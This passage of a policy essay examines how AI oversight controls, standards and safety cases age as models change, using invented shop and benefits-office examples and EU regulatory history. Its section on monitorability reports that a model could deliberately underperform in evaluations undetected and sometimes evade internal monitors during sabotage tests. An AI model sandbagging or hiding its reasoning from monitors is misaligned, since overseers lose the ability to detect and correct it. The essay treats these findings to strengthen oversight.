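Some rules weaken simply because the agent becomes more capable. Suppose the shop also has its agent write programs, and its rule is that a programmer spends an hour checking each finished task. At first, each task is one that would take a person four hours. If the length of task the agent can complete doubles every four months, and the shop always gives it the longest tasks it can handle, then after m months a task would take a person

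L = 4 × 2^(m ÷ 4) hours

After a year, that comes to 32 hours. The programmer still spends an hour checking each task, as the shop's rule requires, but each check now covers eight times as much work. If the agent makes one serious mistake in every 16 hours' worth of work, each task contains an average of 0.25 serious mistakes at the start of the year and two at the end. To examine the work as closely as before, she would need to spend eight hours on each task.

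The four-month doubling time is Anthropic's estimate in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic sells AI systems and may be inclined to emphasise their progress. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a slower doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), but added that the trend may have sped up since 2024. With a seven-month doubling time, a check would cover 3.3 times as much work after a year, so the rule would still weaken considerably.

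An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It describes task difficulty, though it is easily misread as how long the agent can run without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One likely reason is that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) described in January take a person eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) added that errors in the human times may have inflated the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce them by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The shop's 32-hour task therefore requires extrapolating beyond what METR can measure well.

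The trend may not apply to the shop's work. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, the rule for programs weakens as the agent improves, but a rule of one check per refund doesn't, because a refund stays the same size.

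The shop can avoid relying on anyone's trend by tying checking time to the size of the task. Its rule could require one hour of checking for every four hours the task would have taken a person, and whoever assigns the task would record that estimate beforehand. An auditor could then compare the estimate with the hours spent checking. Because longer tasks require more checking, the shop will be tempted to underestimate them, so the auditor should have a programmer re-estimate a few.

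### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and some monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes this in its reasoning than if it leaves it out.

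When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's technical documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

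These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that it acts more as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

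Fewer flags are an improvement only if the monitor is as sensitive as before. Suppose an old model takes 100 harmful actions a year and the monitor catches 90, while a new model takes 50 and the monitor catches 30. (These figures are invented, not estimates for Astra.) Alerts fall from 90 to 30, but uncaught harmful actions rise from 10 to 20. An organisation can detect this loss of sensitivity by running the monitor on records of known harmful actions by the new model and counting how many it catches.

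The decline may continue. Reports that Astra used looped Transformers, which pass their calculations through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything, alarmed several safety experts. According to Fortune (2026), they mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all. A company that buys an agent has little influence over this, but it can record that its monitor depends on readable reasoning, test whether the reasoning is still readable in each new version, and keep a second check based only on actions, such as the shop's parcel count.

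### An update every 30 working days

Suppose the software company updates the claims system every 30 working days. By the earlier calculation, estimating an official's hit rate to within 10 percentage points requires 93 wrong refusals. She encounters 1.5 a day, so this would take 62 working days. By then she would be using the third version, and no version would have been in use long enough to estimate her hit rate on it that precisely.

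The office could plant 93 errors in her caseload within the 30 days. This would add about three cases a day to her usual 30 and raise the share of wrong refusals she sees from 5% to 14%. The result would probably overstate her ordinary hit rate because errors would be more common than usual. The office would also get the result just as the company replaced the version it applied to. Testing all eight officials this way would add about five hours of review a day.

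A smaller test would plant 24 errors per official over the 30 days, or about four a week. This would raise the share of wrong refusals only to 7.5%. Each official's hit rate would be uncertain by about 20 points, so the test could identify only a very weak reviewer, but the team's combined rate would be accurate to within about 7 points. To judge one official more precisely, the office would have to combine her results across several versions.

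Combining them makes sense only if the versions make similar mistakes, and the office can check this without using its officials' time. It could run each new version overnight on 10,000 old claims whose right answers it already knows. The current system wrongly refuses 12 of every 1,200 claims, so the office would expect about 100 wrong refusals, which staff could sort by cause. If the mix of causes has stayed the same, the old hit rates probably still hold. If only the proportions have changed, the office can estimate the new hit rate from its rates for each kind of error, as in the payslip example. If a new kind of error appears, the office needs to test the officials again.

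This replay could mislead the office if the company had trained the new version on the same claims, because the system would then do better on them than on fresh ones. The office should keep its test claims away from the company. The replay also provides better errors to plant than past appeals do, because its wrong refusals come from the new version. A refusal overturned on appeal after eight months comes from a version that the company replaced five or six updates ago.

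### Assumptions, triggers and expiry dates

When the office or the shop tests a control, it should also record the assumptions the control relies on. It can then work out which changes require a retest, and how long to trust the result if nothing seems to have changed.

| Control | What it assumes | What triggers a retest | Longest life of the evidence (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's review of refusals | Known kinds of error, the same screen, at most 30 refusals per official | A new kind of error in the replay, a new screen, a heavier caseload | 6 months |
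| Analyst's weekly threshold | About 240 proposed refusals a day, and a stable false-alarm rate | A new version, or a 10% change in the number of refusals | 3 months |
| Refund cap | Every payment leaves through the capped account, and the supervisor's stop takes effect within 11 minutes | A new payment tool or permission, or a drill that takes longer than 11 minutes | 12 months |
| Filter on the agent's actions | Bad actions resemble those in the last test | A new model version or tool | 3 months |

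The triggers only work if the office learns about the change. Its contract could require the software company to announce each update ten working days ahead and explain what it alters. The office can also catch untested versions itself. Its log already records the model version behind each proposal, so the software could hold any refusal from a version that isn't on the tested list. An engineer would test this block by installing an unlisted version in a test copy and trying to send out a refusal.

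Expiry dates are for changes that no specific event marks, such as drift in the data or an official's growing habit of skimming. OpenAI combines triggers with a fixed review schedule for the safety reports it publishes on its models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

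An expiry date also needs a consequence, or a busy manager will extend it. The office could rule that if the evidence for its officials' review expires, a second official reads each refusal until someone repeats the test. This would add 48 hours of review a day, giving the manager a strong reason to schedule the test in time.

New versions should reach people in stages. OpenAI now has separate stages for research in sandboxes, use by its own employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each one. It had discovered the long-running model's behaviour during limited internal use, and it turned those failures into new tests before restoring access. The benefits office could first run a new version in the background, where nobody acts on the refusals it proposes. It could then use the version for a tenth of the claims, as in the earlier calculation, and finally for all of them.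 The background stage doesn't harm claimants, but it also doesn't test how officials handle the proposed refusals.

Finally, the office needs a way to return to the previous version. Keeping a copy of the old model may not be enough, because the new version may have stored claims in a format the old one can't read, or the company may have shut down the servers that ran the old one. The office could rehearse by switching a test copy back in the middle of a working day, then checking that no claim is missing or duplicated and that officials can carry on within an hour. Going back doesn't undo refusals already sent, so the procedure should also produce a list of them for an official to recheck.

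### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The provider must complete the first assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Human oversight is one of the requirements, so an unplanned update that made wrong refusals much harder for officials to spot might count as a substantial modification, even if the system made fewer of them.

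Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The software company might, for instance, document that the claims system will learn from new payslips every month, and specify the error rates it must stay within. This could make many assessments unnecessary, but the Act doesn't specify how wide such limits may be.

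Modifying a system can also change who is responsible for it. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, an organisation can take on a provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. In the blog's view, off-the-shelf tools built for a specific function usually can't be substantially modified. The benefits office would therefore be more likely to become a provider by asking a general chatbot who is entitled to benefit than by modifying a purpose-built tool. Having an official approve each answer would not prevent this, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

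The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets it instead ask the agency to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled software recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol and the results meet the plan's criteria.

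The office and the software company could write a similar plan into their contract. The company might be allowed to release a retrained payslip reader if the replay of 10,000 claims produced no more than 100 wrong refusals and no new kind of error. A change to the officials' screen would first need a test with officials. Because both sides agree on the pass mark before seeing the result, the company can't lower it later to release an update it has already paid for. But such plans cover only changes somebody foresaw. The company could plan for a better payslip reader, but it would struggle to predict how a completely new underlying model might fail.

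### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries bring evidence like this together in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument made for one context may fail in another.

The benefits office could build a small one. Its main claim might be that, on average, no more than five wrong refusals a day reach claimants. This rests on three supporting claims: the system produces at most 12 wrong refusals a day (from the replay), officials catch at least 60% of them (from the planted errors), and no refusal goes out without a review (from the attempt to send one). Together they imply that at most 12 × 0.40, or 4.8, wrong refusals a day reach claimants. If an update raises the 12 to 14, the result is 5.6 and the main claim fails,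 even though officials catch the same share of errors as before. The office can see which evidence has changed, then improve the system, improve the review or withdraw the update.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for training its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. One guideline would prevent the software that grades a model from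 seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, the model might learn to write reasoning that earns higher scores, which would make that reasoning less informative to monitors.

Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the management rules. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The senior leaders who review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A new finding that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, starts a plan to pause every affected run. The office's table of assumptions also needs a retesting trigger with a consequence, like this last rule. But the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the company hasn't yet shown how often they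 would use it.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a stronger scheme, in which outside auditors could halt a company's development if its safety case didn't convince them. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on much as before, but with the reviewers' approval. He supports assessing risk, but wants direct limits on AI development while a proper science of risk assessment matures. Mowshowitz also doubts that OpenAI's list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he wants the company to carry it out in full.

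Westover's objection is strong where the feared harm has never happened, because nobody can plant a realistic example of it or count how often the controls fail. It is weaker for the benefits office, which can count wrong refusals every month. Even there, a safety case with an outdated hit rate would be worse than none if it led the manager to think nobody needed to check.

### Retesting or freezing the version

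All this testing takes time. Planting 24 errors for each of eight officials takes about 38 hours of review per update, or 320 hours a year. That is about a fifth of one official's reviewing time, not counting the time staff spend preparing the cases and sorting the replay results. Larger organisations face the same problem. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and has skipped some notable releases. When OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, a significant number of its computing jobs stayed paused until engineers moved them to the new safeguards.

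Refusing updates for a year would save the office much of this effort, but it would leave security flaws unfixed and about 250 more people wrongly refused, because the update that fixes most misread payslips would prevent one wrong refusal every working day. The office would also still need expiry dates and planted errors, because the data can drift, new uses can appear and officials can grow used to the system even if the version stays the same.

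On the other hand, an update that doubled the system's wrong refusals would let 4.8 more of them through each day at the old hit rate, nearly five times what the payslip fix saves. Without replay or staged release to catch bad updates, accepting every update would be worthwhile only if good ones were about five times as common as bad ones. With those checks, the office would stop most bad updates early and could accept more of the good ones.

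The benefits office should probably replay every update, release it in stages, and keep planting a few errors all year. It could group minor changes, such as a new screen layout, into two releases a year, which would leave enough time to test each official properly. The shop has a better case for keeping its old agent. That agent already issues refunds well enough, so the shop loses little by waiting, while a new one may have abilities that nobody has tested the cap and the filter against. Both organisations need the old version while they test the new one, so before signing a contract they should ask how long the provider will keep it running.

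## Writing rules and standards while the technology moves

The benefits office can retest its officials within weeks of an update. The European standard that should eventually help it decide what to test is taking much longer. Work on the standard began before the AI Act was law, and it was still a draft when Germany's public comment period closed in October 2026.

### From the request to a draft on oversight

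The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The request, M/593, went to CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The drafters therefore started work while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act.

In April 2024, DIN opened its project for the first part of the series, with a scope that covered the trustworthiness of AI systems in general. The plan later narrowed to a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. A standards catalogue lists 12 February 2025 as the deadline for this part, prEN 18229-1, to enter public enquiry, when anyone in the member countries can comment. The draft entered public enquiry more than 15 months after that date.

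By October 2025, most of the other standards were late too. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already working on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the two organisations would skip the formal vote that normally follows.

Participants at the committee's Copenhagen meeting that November saw a provisional new calendar. The combined document would open for comment on 23 January 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee missed this date too, and then divided the document. In March, Serbia's standards institute registered a Part 3 that still covered both oversight and transparency. On 29 May, DIN opened a project for oversight alone.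 StandICT.eu also lists a part on accuracy, so the series now has at least four parts.

The division allowed the logging draft to proceed separately, and it opened for comment on 28 May 2026. BSI published the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on 30 July. DIN published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

Only one standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has been cited in the Official Journal. It entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). The Commission announced the citation just under a year later, on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. Providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17, which covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). This presumption does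 not extend to the Act's requirements on human oversight.

If the oversight draft takes equally long, the Commission will cite it in July 2027. Forecasts vary, and some have been too early and others too late. WITNESS, a human rights group that sits on some of the committees, expects the remaining standards by early 2027 (*The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written*, 2026). The catalogue that gives a forecast date of May 2027 for the logging standard also gave January 2027 for EN 18286, which came out six months before that date.

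ISO/IEC 42105, an international draft, covers similar topics. The draft, listed in Germany as DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was out for ballot from 24 November 2025 to 16 February 2026. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development. The draft offers guidance on how people can control and monitor AI systems, so the benefits office might find it useful. But following it won't create a presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites a European version. The international standard on AI management systems shows why that may not happen. The European committee found that it didn't cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, and wrote EN 18286 to fill the gap.

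### How far missing standards caused the delay

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of simpler digital rules, the Digital Omnibus, which would have applied the duties for high-risk systems only once standards and other support were in place. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and the regulation they adopted set them at December 2027 and August 2028. Companies will have to comply then even if the standard is late again. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days before BSI published the oversight draft.

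Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the recitals give two official reasons for the postponement, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission presented the package as a way to reduce burdens on business, so it might have sought some relief even if the standards had been ready. Standards on other topics besides oversight were obstacles too. The draft in CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) reached public enquiry only in May 2026, and the logging draft relies on it for some requirements.

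Companies could also have complied without a standard, because harmonised standards are voluntary. In 2025, the software company could have built a working override, tested it with officials and kept the results. It would then have had to persuade a regulator that this was enough, which is a serious expense for a small firm. The missing standards explain quite well why companies wanted more time, but they don't show that the duties had to be delayed.

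The postponement may also help companies less than its length suggests, because the duties were delayed by 16 months and the draft on oversight by more. On the original schedule, the combined document would have entered public enquiry in February 2025. If it had taken as long as EN 18286 from there, the Commission would have cited it about six months before the duties began in August 2026. On the same assumption, the new schedule leaves about four and a half months between the citation of the oversight standard and December 2027, when the duties now begin.

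### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British researcher in technology policy, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, a society could change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover early and correct cheaply.

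The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law adapts. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, is its best-known statement. Marchant, a law professor, argued that many laws assume a static technology, and that legislatures, regulators and courts are becoming slower to adapt. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who co-chairs a UN scientific panel, made a similar complaint in July 2026, saying that AI capabilities are outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (dpa-AFX, *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*).

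Marchant's point about slow institutions fits the European case well. Commission representatives told the Copenhagen meeting that a shortage of technical expertise largely caused the delays. Even if AI had stopped improving in 2023, the committee would still have been short of experts, and the standard would probably still have been late. His point about static laws fits less well. Article 14's open wording was meant to survive technical change, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the Omnibus left the Act's core requirements unchanged. The main exception is agents, which the Act does not define.

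Collingridge's dilemma also applies only partly. Lawmakers had plenty of warning about automated welfare decisions, since the failures of Australia's Robodebt scheme were public before the Commission proposed the Act. They knew less about which forms of oversight work, and experiments still give conflicting results.

In this dilemma, growing dependence should worry claimants and borrowers. Under the transitional rule that Legal 500 describes, the high-risk duties cover an older system only if somebody significantly changes its design after the relevant date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply, but private companies have no equivalent deadline. A lender that puts a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 14, although data protection law would still apply. The postponement gives companies 16 more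 months to install such systems.

The dilemma applies more closely to the most advanced models than to benefit screening. OpenAI learned how persistent its long-running model could be only after its staff had begun to rely on it, but it could still pause access because few people were using it. A limited release follows Collingridge's advice because it keeps mistakes easy to correct while people are still finding out whether they have made any.

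### Six kinds of rule

Besides statutes, governments and companies use standards, official guidance, codes of practice, regulatory sandboxes and company frameworks to regulate oversight. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision, usually before selling it. A company framework is a set of safety rules that a developer writes for itself.

| Instrument | Speed so far | Precision | Who can change it |
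|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Over three years from the AI Act's proposal to its entry into force; eight months to postpone some duties | Low, with terms such as "effective" | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Harmonised standard | Nearly three and a half years from the request to the first citation | Can specify methods and figures | Standards committees, with the Commission deciding what to cite |
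| Official guidance | Workshops on high-risk categories in December 2025; guidelines still in draft in November 2026 | Medium, mostly through examples | The Commission, though courts can disagree with it |
| Code of practice | Under a year for the code on marking AI-generated content | Medium | The drafters whom the Commission convenes; companies choose whether to sign |
| Regulatory sandbox | As long as one trial takes | High, for one system | The regulator and the company |
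| Company framework | As soon as management agrees | Whatever the company chooses | The company |

Quicker instruments aren't always clearer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, was supposed to make a law concrete, but it needed another document to clarify it. The code asks providers to allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret that commitment. The report includes a detailed checklist because the allocation of responsibilities was considered the area where providers most needed clarification.

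Guidance can settle a narrow question well. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, an employer can't rely on a manager's formal sign-off to keep a hiring tool out of the high-risk category. A standards committee might have needed years to agree on that point. However, a court could still reject the Commission's reading.

The rules should probably be divided among statutes, standards and contracts. A statute could require organisations to test their overseers by planting known errors, and to publish the results. That duty would suit both a hospital and a benefits office, and it wouldn't depend on any particular model. A standard could explain how to choose the errors, how many are needed for a reliable estimate and how to report the uncertainty. The benefits office and its supplier would set the pass mark and retesting dates in their contract,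 which they can revise after each update. If the statute required 93 planted errors, Parliament would have to amend it whenever somebody found a better test.

### Who writes the precise part

A precise standard can also hide a political choice. A committee that required officials to catch only 60% of wrong refusals would be deciding how many people may lose their income by mistake. WITNESS, which itself wants more seats for public-interest groups, reports that company representatives overwhelmingly fill the committees because few such groups have the time and technical fluency to take part. CEN and CENELEC reply that their committee has gathered the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, where trade unions, consumers and children's rights campaigners all had representatives. Neither account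 shows how much influence those representatives had on the text.

The measures to speed up the work could reduce that influence. When the organisations skip the formal vote, the committee leaves comments from the public enquiry for the standard's next version. Suppose a claimants' group objected in September 2026 that the oversight draft doesn't require officials to see the claimant's file. Even if the committee agreed, the first edition might not change. The organisations call the shortcut exceptional and temporary, and the committee is supposed to begin the next version immediately after publication. Still, suppliers could have built several years of products to the first edition before the next version is ready.

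Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how open and inclusive the process was. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the matter with the Commission. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records her request for more transparency from the organisations that develop the standards. Openness takes some time, but a shortage of experts delayed the committee much more than having too many campaigners did.

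### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy links the safeguards on its models to what the models can do. It used to include a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. A complete rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

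The rewrite shows how quickly a company can adapt its own rules. Anthropic built the new version around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports without needing approval from a parliament or standards committee. A developer that discovers a new kind of failure can add a safeguard the same week, whereas legislators needed eight months to change some dates in the AI Act.

Anthropic could weaken the policy just as easily. The promise to pause mattered most when it would be hard to keep, with a capable model, poor safeguards and a rival close behind. The new policy removes the promise in that situation. A customer who had relied on the promise in January had no say in the change and no obvious way to enforce the old version.

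The rewrite has a reasonable defence. If Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might take its place, and the world might be no safer. Withdrawing a promise openly is also arguably more honest than leaving in place one that the company expects to break. But this defence implies that a company can't reliably restrain itself under competition, which is a good argument for rules that bind its competitors too.

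An organisation can make its own rules harder to weaken without making them slow to improve. The owner of the refund shop could let herself lower the €2,000 cap at any time but raise it only after 30 days' notice (an invented figure) and a new test. This would stop her from raising it on a busy afternoon because customers were complaining. A developer could apply the same delay to its safety framework and let an outside body confirm that it had waited.

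### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor examines an organisation at intervals and reports what she finds. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for longer and can see tests and incidents as they happen. Both address the problem that a company has reasons to judge itself favourably.

Auditors can compare several companies and are easier to keep independent, especially if someone other than the audited company chooses them. Their main weakness is timing. The benefits office's system changes about eight times a year, so an annual audit would examine about one version in eight. The supplier also knows when the auditor is coming.

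An embedded evaluator could examine all eight versions, and might hear from an engineer that a test had gone badly before anyone wrote the official account. But she sees only one company, depends on it for access, and after a year among its engineers may come to share their view of which risks are acceptable. Her contract has to establish whether she may publish a finding the company dislikes and whom she can call if it ignores her. If she can do neither, her role is close to that of an unpaid adviser to the company, even if her title reassures people.

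European governments want some version of both. Finland and Estonia have called for an independent capacity to assess the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary wants a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, which would reduce the risk of leaks but shrink a pool of candidates that the standards committee has already found to be small. Regulators currently depend heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and without its own evaluators it can check only some of their answers.

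Companies have begun to accept outside testing voluntarily. In November 2026, ten of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, joined six governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Because the companies agreed only to "some" testing, they can also decide which models the testers see.

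### The dispute over slowing the technology

If institutions can't keep up with AI, governments could make the institutions faster or the technology slower. Until 2026, few heads of AI companies argued publicly for slowing down. On 12 September that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded evaluators at AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The other two proposals need competitors and governments to agree, so they address the weakness that Anthropic's rewrite exposed in February.

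Four days later, the president of the European Commission took a similar position, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Forsdick's *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* (2026) reported that European executives at Anthropic and Microsoft had joined the calls for a slowdown. By 1 December, EU ministers were asking for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

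In late September, US President Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Most of the leading developers are American, so a slowdown without the United States would leave them out.

The best argument for slowing down is that competition leaves too little time for testing. A company that waits for its evaluators loses customers to one that doesn't, even if both would rather wait. Opponents can reply that delay also harms people. For every working day that the benefits office postpones the update that fixes misread payslips, one more person is wrongly refused. A slowdown that some countries ignore might also give the lead to developers with weaker safeguards, and an agreement among today's largest companies could protect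 them from new competitors. The strength of these replies depends largely on whether a slowdown would cover everyone near the frontier, and on how bad the worst failures could be.

Whether slower frontier AI development would help also depends on what the extra time is for. It would help an organisation whose tests become outdated with every new version. It would have done much less for the European oversight standard, because the committee was short of experts. Some of those experts might have been easier to recruit if AI companies had been hiring less, but that is speculation. A government that wanted the standard sooner could have paid more people to write it.

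The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group took a middle position on 16 November 2026. In a joint statement in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They say lower-risk uses may advance more quickly, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate systems independently of the companies that develop them.

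This is more useful than a single brake because it ties the pace to the harm, but it leaves the hard terms undefined. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary on the statement, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each. She may change any placement, and her employer calls this the safeguard. The advisers' phrase "meaningful human oversight" doesn't establish that 12 seconds is too few.

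The advisers' test gives different results for the two invented systems. The shop can cancel a refund during the 15-minute hold, and its cap limits the loss from a sudden fault, so it could adopt a new agent fairly quickly once it has tested both safeguards. At the benefits office, a claimant who is wrongly refused can lose her home before she wins her appeal. The office should therefore take longer over each new version, even if its supplier, other suppliers and the US president want to move quickly.
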